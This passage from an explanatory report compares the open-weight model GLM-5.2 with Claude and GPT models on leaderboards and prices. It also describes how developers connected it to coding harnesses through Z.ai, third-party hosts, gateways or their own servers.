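P(A beats B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)), and rating = 400 × log₁₀(*s*)

It follows that only the difference between two ratings, *d*, matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 400-point lead means that A is ten times as strong and should win 91% of the time, while a 10-point lead means it is only 1.059 times as strong and should win 51.4% of the time.

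GLM-5.2 had a rating of 1,360 on Design Arena, about 10 points above Fable 5, according to Kimchi's *GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 on one leaderboard* (2026). With that lead, voters would prefer GLM-5.2's page to Fable 5's in about 514 of 1,000 comparisons. It would take roughly 4,600 direct votes to reliably distinguish this from an even split.

Design Arena's users may not have voted directly between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 in June. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off the day before Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available, and Design Arena has competing models produce their designs at the same time. Unless the site had early access to GLM-5.2, it must have compared the two indirectly, through their results against other models. The rating method allows this, but an indirect comparison makes a 10-point lead even less certain.

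GLM-5.2's win was also limited to a narrow task. Design Arena's *How GLM-5.2 Beat Fable 5 at Website Design* says that GLM-5.2 ranked first for web pages that a model writes in a single response, without working as an agent. It came second to Fable 5 in games, data visualisation and 3D design, and fourth in interface components such as buttons and menus.

Design Arena examined a thousand randomly chosen websites made by GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 to learn why voters liked GLM-5.2's pages. GLM-5.2 tended to reuse a few attractive layouts even for very different requests, while Fable 5's pages varied more. GLM-5.2 was also good at using ready-made code for charts and 3D graphics, which other models often get wrong. It used such code in 21% of sessions, and its win rate in those was 6 percentage points higher.

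A developer who needs one good-looking page may be happy with a familiar layout, but a design agency would soon notice the repetition. Lambert says the site's rankings have a mixed reputation, especially among designers.

Code Arena uses similar votes, but its models work as agents on web development, using tools over several steps. On 19 June, Arena (2026) rated Fable 5 at 1,654 and GLM-5.2 at 1,593, from 391,241 votes on 90 models. At that gap, voters should prefer Fable 5 about 59% of the time. Digital Applied (2026) lists Opus 4.7 at 1,566 and Opus 4.8 at 1,561, so GLM-5.2 was ahead of every Claude model still on sale.

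Code Arena also has a separate ranking for plain HTML pages, in which GLM-5.2 came fourth, according to Arena. Design Arena had ranked it first for much the same kind of page. Both rankings are based on which result people prefer, so the difference probably comes from the requests, the voters or the way the models worked, and neither shows conclusively which model makes the best web pages.

### Documents, spreadsheets and presentations

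GLM-5.2 did well on both of Artificial Analysis's tests of office work. In one of them, GDPval-AA v2, a panel of AI models compares work such as reports and spreadsheets. GLM-5.2 scored 1,524 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,514. The Next Web wrote that GLM-5.2 "tops" this test, but Artificial Analysis said only that it led the open-weight models and was effectively level with GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 also led by 10 points on Design Arena, and headlines called that a win.

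AA-Briefcase is harder. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, with 91 tasks and nearly 2,000 files between them. The files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. A model might have to find the right figures in these files and use them to build a financial model or a board presentation. Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks secret so developers cannot train on them.

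The score combines a checklist of facts and requirements with comparisons of the quality of the analysis and presentation. Fable 5 scored 1,587, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. If these scores worked like ordinary Elo ratings, Opus 4.8 would beat GLM-5.2 about 63% of the time, and Fable 5 would beat GLM-5.2 about 86% of the time. GPT-5.5 came fourth, with a score of 1,159 in a later update by Artificial Analysis (2026), about 100 points below GLM-5.2.

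Even Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, so none of these models could do such work unsupervised. The Claude models did better partly because they could check how their documents looked. Fable 5 inspected its documents as images 21 times per task on average and Opus 4.8 did so 12 times, and the two led on presentation. GLM-5.2 cannot take in images, so it could not detect that a chart covered the text beside it.

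### First places that depended on Fable 5's absence

Tom's Hardware said in its headline that GLM-5.2 "tops AI ranking charts amid Anthropic Fable 5 ban". Leaderboards kept Fable 5's scores after Anthropic withdrew the model, so readers can easily rank GLM-5.2 with and without it.

| Ranking, June 2026 | With Fable 5 | Without Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Design Arena, single-response web pages | 1st | 1st |
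| Intelligence Index, open-weight models only | 1st | 1st |
| Code Arena | 2nd | 1st |
| Design Arena, games, data visualisation and 3D | 2nd | 1st |
| AA-Briefcase | 3rd | 2nd |
| Intelligence Index, all models | 4th | 3rd |
| DeepSWE | 5th | 4th |

The suspension therefore gave GLM-5.2 first place on Code Arena and in three Design Arena categories. It did not affect GLM-5.2's lead among open-weight models, since Fable 5 is closed, or its narrow win on Design Arena's web pages.

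Tom's Hardware also wrote that GLM-5.2 "holds the top accessible position", partly because the models ahead of it were mostly two from Anthropic, one of which had been switched off. This was true for web development but not in general. Opus 4.8, which was still on sale, beat GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, AA-Briefcase and all seven coding tests in Z.ai's table. GPT-5.5 beat it on the Intelligence Index, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE.

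### What developers thought of it

Developers who used GLM-5.2 for their own work were often more enthusiastic than its scores suggested. Lambert ran it in Claude Code to help make course material, and called it the first open-weight model that "feels right" in a coding harness. He thought no open-weight model since DeepSeek R1 had caused as much excitement. But he admitted that he had not yet tried recent competitors such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.7, so he could not be sure that GLM-5.2 was the first.

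Vercel chief executive Guillermo Rauch wrote that he was "almost shocked" at how good GLM-5.2 was at coding. Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, used it all day and called it the "first open model that passes the bar as a daily driver", according to Shen. He found it more direct than GPT-5.5, which he felt was too wordy and repetitive when explaining itself.

People who follow new models closely wrote these short posts in the first days after release. Martin Alderson's *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)* (2026) gave a fuller account after about two weeks. Alderson, who normally used Opus, found it almost impossible to tell that he was using GLM-5.2 instead in Claude Code, apart from the speed and the lack of image input.

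Alderson's experience and the DeepSWE results are compatible. Much of a programmer's day goes to small changes, reviews and questions that either model can handle, so a difference appears only when a task is hard enough for one of them to fail. Arena's ranking of agents is consistent with this. According to Lambert, GLM-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting matched Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off.

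Willison found the new model uneven even on his light-hearted drawing tests. He had complained about GLM-5's bicycle in February, but GLM-5.2 drew the pelican and the bicycle very well and animated them without a serious fault. Its opossum on an electric scooter, however, was hardly recognisable and much worse than GLM-5.1's.

### Faults in daily use

Alderson's main complaint was that GLM-5.2 was slow, because it reasoned at length before it acted. He did not mind this when it reviewed code in the background, but his attention wandered when he was waiting for an answer. On the Intelligence Index, about 37,000 of the 43,000 tokens it wrote per task were reasoning.

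Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.2 took 16.3 minutes per task on AA-Briefcase, compared with 11 minutes for GPT-5.5 and 23 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 spends much of its effort on such tasks checking its own documents, which it would not do for a small change to a program. Speed also varies between hosts.

Some users may have made GLM-5.2 slower than necessary by following advice, which Lambert mentions, to always run it at Max, its highest reasoning setting. The Decoder reports that in Z.ai's own measurements, the next setting down, High, performed nearly as well on coding and used far fewer tokens.

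The lack of image input was harder to work around. Alderson had come to rely on Opus to read screenshots, scanned documents and design files, none of which GLM-5.2 could read. Willison had assumed that a model needed image input to be very good at web development, so the Code Arena result surprised him. GLM-5.2 can evidently write good web pages without image input, but developers still have to describe in words what a screenshot would have shown.

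Alderson had not expected web search to matter, but nearly every agent session turned out to need a lot of it, for example to look up documentation. Z.ai's search tool was slow and gave poor results, and Fireworks, another host he tried, had none. He partly solved the problem by telling the agent to search with a separate command-line program. The fault is in the services around GLM-5.2, so another company could fix it without training the model further.

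### The gap in months

Several people and institutions described the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models as a length of time. Lambert compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, which he said was the first model to make coding agents really useful to him. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights 204 days later, or a little under seven months. This estimate of the gap depends on his impression that the two models are equally useful.

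The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like the best closed models of four to seven months earlier on tests of hacking ability. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but lagged behind the American frontier. In May, the center had estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind.

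## What GLM-5.2 cost against Claude and GPT models

Depending on the report, GLM-5.2 cost a quarter, a fifth, a sixth or a thirteenth as much as its American rivals. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because some compare only the price of output tokens while others compare the cost of whole tasks. The rival also varies between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### List prices in June 2026

All three companies charge separately for new input, cached input (the recently processed text that sellers discount) and output.

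| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |

The American prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, and Z.ai's from Artificial Analysis.

GLM-5.2's price advantage was largest for output, which cost 18% as much as Opus 4.8's and 15% as much as GPT-5.5's. New input cost 28% as much as either model's, and cached input 52%. Alderson compared output prices when he put GLM-5.2 at less than 20% of Opus's price, and this comparison can produce figures of a fifth or a sixth. Fortune (2026) also compared output prices, but against Fable 5, and GLM-5.2's $4.40 is about an eleventh of Fable 5's $50.

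### One job at four prices

Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 while fixing a bug in a large program. The job costs $3.24 on GLM-5.2, with $2.80 for input and 44 cents for output. It costs $12.50 on Opus 4.8, $13 on GPT-5.5 and $25 on Fable 5. GLM-5.2 therefore costs about a quarter as much as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and about an eighth as much as Fable 5.

GLM-5.2 often reasons at length, so it may produce more output tokens than competing models. If it produces 200,000, the bill rises to $3.68, a small increase because most of the bill is for input.

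Caching changes this. Z.ai's *Overview*, a later guide to its subscription, estimates allowances for users who have 95% to 98% of their input cached. At 95%, the agent reads 1.9 million tokens at the cached price and the other 100,000 at the full price.

| The same job | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $3.24 | $12.50 | $13.00 | $25.00 |
| No caching, GLM-5.2 writes twice as much | $3.68 | $12.50 | $13.00 | $25.00 |
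| 95% of input cached | $1.07 | $3.95 | $4.45 | $7.90 |
| 95% cached, GLM-5.2 writes twice as much | $1.51 | $3.95 | $4.45 | $7.90 |

Across the four rows, GLM-5.2 costs between 26% and 38% as much as Opus 4.8. Caching cuts every bill by at least half, but it also makes output a larger share of the total, so GLM-5.2's extra output matters more. Even with caching, GLM-5.2 would have to write about 750,000 tokens, more than seven times as many as Opus 4.8, to cost the same.

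GLM-5.2's relative price depends on the mix of token types. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2* calculates a blended price of $0.90 per million tokens, assuming 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. The same mix costs $3.85 on Opus 4.8, $4.35 on GPT-5.5 and $7.70 on Fable 5. GLM-5.2 therefore costs about a fifth as much as GPT-5.5 for this mix, compared with a quarter for the job above.

If both models use the same number of tokens, Fable 5 costs at most 11.4 times as much as GLM-5.2, and only on a job with no input. To cost thirteen times as much, Fable 5 must use more tokens than GLM-5.2. That could easily happen on a test such as AA-Briefcase, where Fable 5 kept checking its documents as images, since every image adds input.

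### Surcharges and discounts

The table omits OpenAI's surcharge for long prompts, which doubles the input price of GPT-5.5 and raises the output price by half for any session in which a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The surcharge would bring the job without caching to $24.50, nearly the price of Fable 5. Anthropic's rates stay the same up to a million tokens.

Anthropic charges 25% more than its ordinary input price to store text in the cache for five minutes, which would add about 13 cents to the cached job on Opus 4.8. Z.ai's *Pricing* page listed cache storage as free "for a limited time" in May, before GLM-5.2 came out.

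The number of tokens in the same text also varies between models. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it warns that the same text may now take up to 35% more of them. Opus 4.8 has the same list price as Opus 4.6, but a customer who sends it the same files may pay a third more. The estimate for the job above assumes equal token counts for every model, so it may understate the Claude bills.

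Batch processing narrows GLM-5.2's price advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI halve their prices for work that can wait, such as sorting a large archive overnight. *Is GLM-5.2 cheaper than the frontier?*, a post on a personal website, notes that Z.ai published no such discount and estimates that the price gap falls from about five times to 2.5 times as a result. With the discount, Opus 4.8 would cost $6.25 for the job without caching, a little under twice as much as GLM-5.2. A coding agent can rarely use the discount, because it needs each answer before it can take the next step.

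### What a whole task cost

The cost of using a model depends on how many tokens it uses as well as its list price. Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task by dividing each model's total bill for the Intelligence Index by the number of tasks. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.46 per task, compared with $0.25 for GLM-5.1. Although Z.ai had left the list price unchanged, a customer who switched from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 could expect to pay 84% more for the same work.

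GLM-5.2 wrote 43,000 tokens per task, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1. At $4.40 per million tokens, that output cost about 19 and 11 cents respectively. The remaining cost, which must be mostly input, roughly doubled from about 14 to 27 cents, probably because GLM-5.2 took more steps and reread its earlier work at each one.

GLM-5.2 was still much cheaper than the American models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says, based on Artificial Analysis's measurements, that developers could get abilities similar to those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for "as little as a quarter of the cost". This would put the more expensive of those two models at about $1.84 per task. *Is GLM-5.2 cheaper than the frontier?* found GLM-5.2 cheaper than both at every reasoning setting with published results.

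The cloud-services company DoiT quotes a later Artificial Analysis figure of $2.75 per task for Fable 5. GLM-5.2's $0.46 is a sixth of that, although the tests may have changed between the two measurements. According to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), the research firm Rhodium found in September that most leading Chinese models cost $0.04 to $0.50 for a standard task, while the most expensive Claude models cost $2 to $4.

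GLM-5.2 was one of the most expensive Chinese models. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.05 per index task, MiniMax-M3 cost $0.18 and Kimi K2.6 cost $0.31. All three were cheaper than GLM-5.2 but scored at least seven points lower on the index. Artificial Analysis found no model that matched GLM-5.2's score for less money.

OpenAI set GPT-5.5's list price at twice that of GPT-5.4, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* reports that actual costs on OpenRouter rose less. For inputs longer than 10,000 tokens, the new model's answers were 19% to 34% shorter, which offset part of the price increase.

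### The $4,811, $3,357 and $544 figures

The gap looked larger in another set of figures. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that Artificial Analysis had put the cost of the top models at $4,811 for Claude, $3,357 for ChatGPT and $544 for GLM. According to Vested Finance's *Can a Chinese Startup Tank the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs?*, each figure is the total cost of running that developer's most capable model through the same ten evaluations.

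None of the figures is for GLM-5.2. The article had been published by 20 May, almost four weeks before Z.ai released the model, so the $544 must be for GLM-5.1 or an earlier version. The Claude figure is probably for Opus 4.7, since Opus 4.8 appears in Anthropic's price list *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on 27 May. The figures also cover a different number of evaluations from version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, which has nine.

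By these figures, Claude cost almost nine times as much as GLM, and ChatGPT about six times as much. If the $544 was for GLM-5.1, and GLM-5.2 cost 84% more on these tests too, GLM-5.2 would have cost about $1,000. Claude would then have cost a little under five times as much.

### Subscriptions

Many individual developers pay a monthly fee rather than a price per token. In July, Z.ai's GLM Coding Plan cost from $18 a month for the Lite tier to $160 for Max. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives a range of $12.60 to $112, which appears to be the monthly rate when paying a year in advance. Amplifying, which tracks coding tools, lists Max at $1,344 a year, or $112 a month.

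Until about 11 February, new customers could get the Lite plan for the equivalent of $3 a month, according to PG (2026) on the help site TechRounder. By April it cost $18, which was $2 less than Claude Pro, Anthropic's entry-level subscription. PG described Lite's usage limits as roughly three times those of Claude Pro.

Z.ai's *Plan Update Announcement* (2026) gives the limits that applied until the end of July. The Lite plan allowed about 80 prompts every five hours and 400 a week. Pro allowed five times as many as Lite, and Max twenty times as many. A prompt is one user request, which Z.ai expected to lead to 15 to 20 model calls.

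Each GLM-5.2 prompt counted as three during peak hours, from 2 pm to 6 pm Singapore time on weekdays, so a Lite customer could send only about 27 prompts in five hours. Peak hours were in the middle of the night in New York but between 8 am and noon in Berlin, so the plan suited Americans better than Europeans. According to the software company HyScaler, prompts outside peak hours normally counted as two, but under a promotion they counted as one until the end of September.

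HyScaler also notes that GLM's Pro and Max tiers had higher sticker prices than Claude Code. For Max, this depends on which Anthropic plan is compared, since $160 was more than Anthropic's $100 Max plan but less than its $200 one.

Subscriptions from all three companies were much cheaper than buying the same tokens through their APIs. Z.ai valued its full monthly quota at 15 to 30 times the subscription fee. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that a $200 ChatGPT plan could provide up to $14,000 of use at API prices, or 70 times the fee, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*.

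OpenAI's larger subscription discount could cancel out most of Z.ai's price advantage. At API prices, Z.ai's $160 plan was worth $2,400 to $4,800, enough for about 740 to 1,480 of the $3.24 jobs. The $14,000 of usage in OpenAI's plan would cover about 1,080 jobs at $13 each. A customer who used the whole allowance would get 5 to 9 jobs per dollar from Z.ai and about 5 from OpenAI, assuming the $14,000 applies to GPT-5.5 and this mix of tokens. GLM-5.2 therefore saved a lot of money for companies that paid by the token, but much less for a programmer with a full-price ChatGPT subscription.

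The American discounts could be withdrawn. Alderson mentions that Anthropic announced it would charge API rates when subscribers ran Claude Code without a person at the keyboard, then backed down. The API-tools company Apidog wrote that Claude subscriptions would include Fable 5 only until 23 June, when subscribers would have to start buying credits for it at the full $10 and $50 rates. The suspension began on 12 June, so subscribers had the model at no extra charge for only three days.

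On 30 July Z.ai also replaced prompt limits with credits for new customers. It deducts credits according to the tokens used, so a user who sends long files uses up the allowance faster than one who asks short questions. The new plans still started at $18 a month. Existing customers kept their price and limits until the end of the billing period, and most could renew.

### How much of the American price was margin

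Alderson argued that Anthropic and OpenAI charged so much more because their gross margins were high. He estimated by "napkin maths" that computing costs about a tenth of a $25 price per million tokens, leaving a gross margin of 90%. He also cited leaked accounts that suggest OpenAI's gross margin was about 60%, though that figure also reflects other costs, such as customer support and payment processing.

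The difference affects whether the American companies could match GLM-5.2's price. At a 90% margin, a million output tokens from Opus 4.8 would cost Anthropic $2.50 to produce, so it could charge GLM-5.2's price of $4.40 without losing money. At a 60% margin, they would cost $10 to produce, and Anthropic would lose $5.60 per million tokens at that price.

Hosts' prices provide some support for his view. Hosts have no training costs to recover, and Alderson found that the going rate for GLM-5.2 was still around $4.40. Unless they were selling at a loss, running the model cost them less than that. He expected the price to fall further, citing an estimate by the company Wafer that AMD processors could run GLM-5.2 at a cost per token 2.75 times lower than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Anthropic does not disclose the size of Opus 4.8, which may be much more expensive to run than GLM-5.2.

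Price cuts in July also suggest that some margins were large. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model for bulk work, by 80% three weeks after launch. If OpenAI still covered its running costs afterwards, the original margin was at least 80%. OpenAI may instead have accepted losses to keep customers, since DeepSeek was selling V4 Flash at 28 cents per million output tokens. GLM-5.2 was no longer especially cheap compared with V4 Flash, though Moonshot's new Kimi K3 cost $15.

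However, as Alderson himself points out, a high margin on each token does not guarantee a profit. A developer spends heavily on training a model before selling access to it, and has to recover that money from later sales. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* shows Anthropic spending $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on running its models. If Anthropic charged only what it costs to answer requests, it could not pay for the next model.

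This is even more true of Z.ai. Voronoi estimates that Z.ai spent $180 million on computing for research and about $10 million on computing for customers, a ratio of 18 to 1. Investors were covering most of that spending. Huxiu reports that Z.ai raised more than 30 billion yuan through its stock-market listing and a later share sale. GLM-5.2's price shows roughly what it cost to run such a model in June 2026, but not what Z.ai would need to charge to pay for developing one.

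### When the cheaper model costs more

A failed task still uses tokens. DoiT therefore divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

Expected cost per solved task = cost per attempt / probability of success

GLM-5.2 solved 44% of DeepSWE tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 67%. If each attempt cost as much as the job without caching, a solved task would cost $7.36 on GLM-5.2 and $19.40 on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would therefore cost 2.6 times as much per solved task, compared with four times as much per attempt.

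PitchBook (2026), an investment-research company, uses the same calculation and claims that a model at a quarter of the price is not cheaper if it needs three attempts. Its token cost would still be lower, at three quarters of the cost of one attempt with the more expensive model. But PitchBook is right that the formula makes cheap models look better than they are, because it treats every attempt as independent. A model that has misunderstood a task will often misunderstand it again, and the developer then pays for several failures without getting a solution.

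People's time is a larger cost than tokens. Over 100 of these tasks, GLM-5.2 would save $976 in tokens compared with GPT-5.5 but leave 23 more unsolved, a saving of about $42 per extra failure. That covers 28 minutes of a developer's time at $90 an hour, so GPT-5.5 would be cheaper if finding and fixing each failure took longer than that. On routine work that both models can do, GLM-5.2 has few extra failures and keeps nearly all of its price advantage.

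## How developers switched: compatible endpoints, hosts and self-hosting

Individual developers could switch to GLM-5.2 in minutes without leaving Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses many already used, because Z.ai and other sellers had made the model work with them. Companies also had to decide whose machines would process their code.

### Changing the address, the key and the model name

Anthropic and OpenAI use different formats for messages between a harness and a model, and a harness works only with a service that accepts its format. Z.ai and the American host Fireworks AI accept both, according to Alderson, so Claude Code can send them the same requests it would send to Anthropic.

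To switch Claude Code to GLM-5.2, a developer takes four steps:

1. Open an account with Z.ai or a host and create a key, a password that tells the seller whom to bill.
2. Put the seller's address and the key in Claude Code's settings file.
3. Assign a GLM model to each of the names Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which Claude Code uses when it requests a model.
4. Restart Claude Code.

The third step, setting the model names, is easy to miss. The automatic set-up script in *Claude Code*, Z.ai's guide for subscribers, fills in the address and the key but leaves all three model names at their default, the older GLM-4.7. A developer who ran only the script could have tested GLM-4.7 believing it was GLM-5.2. The manual instructions assign GLM-5.2 to Opus and Sonnet, and GLM-4.7 to Haiku. They also let Claude Code use the full million-token context and wait up to 50 minutes for a reply.

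Codex needs similar changes. In *How to run GLM-5.2 in any harness*, a guide from Baseten, another American host, the developer adds Baseten's address to Codex's settings and creates a profile that names GLM-5.2. Codex sends every request to Baseten when started with that profile, and otherwise uses the developer's normal settings. Baseten says setup takes under five minutes.

Fireworks automated the change with a free program called FireConnect. One command switches Claude Code to Fireworks, and another restores the old settings from a backup. Lambert found FireConnect very easy to set up. According to Fireworks AI's *Overview*, it also works with Codex, Cursor, VS Code and several other coding tools.

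Developers can use different models for different tasks. According to Fireworks AI's *Claude Code*, FireConnect by default assigns a fast GLM model to the names Opus and Fable, GLM-5.1 to Sonnet, and DeepSeek V4 Flash to Haiku and to the helper agents that Claude Code starts for smaller jobs.

### What stopped working

Images and web search caused the most trouble. Lambert found that a single image could stop a session. This probably happened because the harness resends the whole conversation, including the rejected image, at every step.

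Web search failed for a different reason. Anthropic's servers run Claude's searches, so a developer who changes the address loses search along with the model. Alderson therefore had to add his own search program.

Claude Code's cost estimates were also wrong, because it kept using Anthropic's list prices. Fireworks warns that a session on its GLM model may appear to cost as much as one on Opus. Developers had to check the real cost with FireConnect or on their Fireworks bill.

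### How quickly American platforms offered it

At least two American companies, Fireworks and the internet-services company Cloudflare, offered GLM-5.2 on 16 June, the day Z.ai published the weights. Fireworks announced it in *GLM 5.2 is live on Fireworks inference, day zero*. Cloudflare's *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026) lists a context window of 262,144 tokens at launch, a quarter of the model's maximum. An agent that started with 20,000 tokens and added 2,000 at every step would fill that window after 121 steps.

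Vercel's *GLM 5.2 is now available on AI Gateway* announced the model with its full context window and no markup on the providers' prices. Vercel's model page lists sixteen providers, each with the date 16 June, but this is probably the model's release date rather than the day each provider began offering it.

Nvidia followed on 2 July with a trial service for the model. Nvidia's model page lists function calling, which lets a model use tools, as unsupported, so the trial was of little use for coding agents, even though GLM-5.2 itself can call tools.

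The largest cloud companies were more cautious or indirect. Microsoft sells GLM-5.2 through its Foundry platform, but Fireworks runs it. AWS's *Z.AI* lists the Z.ai models on Amazon's Bedrock service, including GLM-5 and the later GLM-5.3 but not GLM-5.2. Amazon may have skipped GLM-5.2 or removed it when GLM-5.3 arrived.

### Z.ai's own API and subscription

Buying from Z.ai was the simplest choice. The seller is a Singapore company, and Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026) place disputes under Singapore law. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) states that the company "generally" processes data in Singapore but allows transfers to affiliated companies elsewhere, so data is not guaranteed to stay there.

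Z.ai may use an individual's prompts and the model's answers to develop its products. It promises not to do this with content from businesses and developers who use its API unless they agree, and says it does not store that content. It is unclear which rules apply to a programmer who buys the Coding Plan for personal use. Alderson considered the subscription's terms on training and data retention very lax, and thought large companies would almost certainly find Z.ai's own service unacceptable.

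Z.ai's terms bar users in the United States from sending it protected health information, private financial data covered by banking law, or technical data covered by US export rules. A hospital or bank could still use the service for other work, but it would have to keep such data out of every prompt.

Z.ai may also discontinue the service at any time, and it limits its liability to $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater. Its own API therefore suited individuals and small companies working on code that was not secret, especially if they could quickly move elsewhere.

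### American and European hosts

A host runs its own copy of GLM-5.2, so a customer's code need not reach Z.ai. Fireworks says it never forwards requests to another company and does not record prompts or answers by default. However, according to its model page, its Responses API keeps data for 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. This matters to Codex users because FireConnect connects Codex through that API.

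The terms for the same model may depend on where a customer buys it. In *FW-GLM-5.2*, Microsoft warns Foundry customers that their data will leave its systems for Fireworks and that its usual commitments on data location will not apply. A company that chose Microsoft for those commitments would have to assess Fireworks separately. European customers could keep their data in the EU with hosts such as the French cloud company Scaleway, according to the gateway company Opper.

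Hosts also run different versions of the model. Fireworks offers the original 16-bit weights, while others compress them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Fireworks tested its copy on the GPQA Diamond science questions, and it answered 181 of 198 correctly, or 91.4%, compared with the 91.2% Z.ai had reported. This is good evidence that Fireworks set up the model correctly, but the test does not cover long coding sessions or other hosts.

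Speed also varied widely. ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 36 providers on 29 October, with measured speeds from 49 tokens per second at GMI Cloud to 353 at CoreWeave. Baseten's measured speed was 137, though it had advertised more than 280. For most companies a host was the best choice, since it offered a conventional contract and required no hardware.

### Gateways

When one host fails, a gateway can pass the request to another. Opper reports that individual hosts of GLM-5.2 were available 97.36% of the time on average over 30 days, while its gateway always had at least one working host. At that average, a developer relying on one host would have had about 19 hours without service in that period. Opper sells the gateway, so it has an interest in the comparison.

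The drawback is that the developer may not know which provider will receive a request. Vercel's providers include Z.ai and StreamLake, a cloud service of the Chinese company Kuaishou. Customers accept the terms of whichever provider they use. If a developer puts an American host first in Vercel's settings, the gateway may still send requests to the others when that host fails. To keep data away from them, the developer has to use a stricter setting that allows only named hosts. Another setting limits requests to providers that retain no data.

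OpenRouter's *Z.ai* describes a similar choice between the fastest providers, the cheapest ones and a balance of the two. Gateways worked well for trying GLM-5.2 and comparing hosts, but for confidential work, developers first had to restrict which hosts the gateway could use.

### Running it on one's own machines

Running GLM-5.2 in-house keeps prompts and code inside the company, and the MIT licence is the only agreement with Z.ai. The main obstacle is memory. The full version stores each parameter in two bytes and takes up 1.51 terabytes. At one byte each, the parameters take up about 753 gigabytes, and at four bits each, at least about 377 gigabytes. The machine also needs memory for the text it is processing.

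*Bring Claude Code On‑Prem with AMD Instinct GPUs* (Lashab and Li, 2026) describes a company server that runs the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 for Claude Code. The download is 756 gigabytes, and the server has eight AMD processors with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or about 2.3 terabytes in total. The remaining memory leaves room for long contexts and several users.

This set-up takes more work than renting. The program that runs GLM-5.2 on the server uses OpenAI's format, so a second program has to translate Claude Code's requests. Lashab and Li found that with a simple connection instead of the second program, commands arrived incomplete or Claude Code crashed. The developer's computer reaches the server through an encrypted connection, and the system can work without internet access. This set-up suits companies with secret code or patient records, provided they have staff to maintain it.

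Smaller machines need more heavily compressed versions of GLM-5.2. The software company Unsloth published several and measured how often each version's most likely next token matched the original model's.

| Version | Approximate size | Same first choice as the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 240 GB | 82% |
| 1-bit | 210 GB | 76.2% |

The sizes follow from the 84% and 86% reductions reported in Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF*. Both versions are larger than their names suggest because Unsloth stores some parameters with more bits. Unsloth describes its 4-bit and 5-bit versions as "generally lossless".

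These percentages don't measure how many coding tasks the compressed models can solve. A different token may be a harmless synonym or a wrong file name, and an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens has many chances to make a serious mistake. Lashab and Li warn that heavy compression harms reasoning and tool use. AMD sells the large servers that avoid the need for such compression, while Unsloth promotes compression, so a company would need to test a compressed version on its own work.

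Small machines are also slow. On the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 wrote an average of 43,000 tokens per task. The table shows how long generating that many tokens would take at speeds reported by ModelIndex.ai, Unsloth and one of Unsloth's users. It leaves out the time needed to read files and run commands.

| Where GLM-5.2 ran | Tokens per second | Time to write 43,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, 4-bit | 353 | 2 minutes |
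| Baseten, 8-bit | 137 | 5 minutes |
| GMI Cloud, 8-bit | 49 | 15 minutes |
| Mac Studio with 256 GB, 1-bit | 21.6 | 33 minutes |
| Workstation with two graphics cards, 4-bit | 3 | 4 hours |

The workstation was expensive, with two Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 cards and 512 gigabytes of system memory. The cards could not hold the whole model, so much of it ran from the slower system memory. It took more than two and a half minutes just to process a prompt of 12,232 tokens. Individuals could run GLM-5.2 at home, but it was rarely practical for agent work.

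### What happens when a seller withdraws the model

Fireworks stopped offering GLM-5.2 on its shared, pay-per-token service on 25 September and told customers to move to GLM-5.3. Customers could still rent dedicated machines to run GLM-5.2 or go to another host. A month later, ModelIndex.ai still listed 36 providers of the model. By contrast, no other company could offer Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it.

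Nobody can remotely delete a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, but a government could still make it illegal for companies under its authority to host or use the model. An American ban on hosting would require American hosts to stop selling access, and a ban on use would also prevent their American customers from lawfully switching to a foreign host.

### Minutes for a developer, months for a large company

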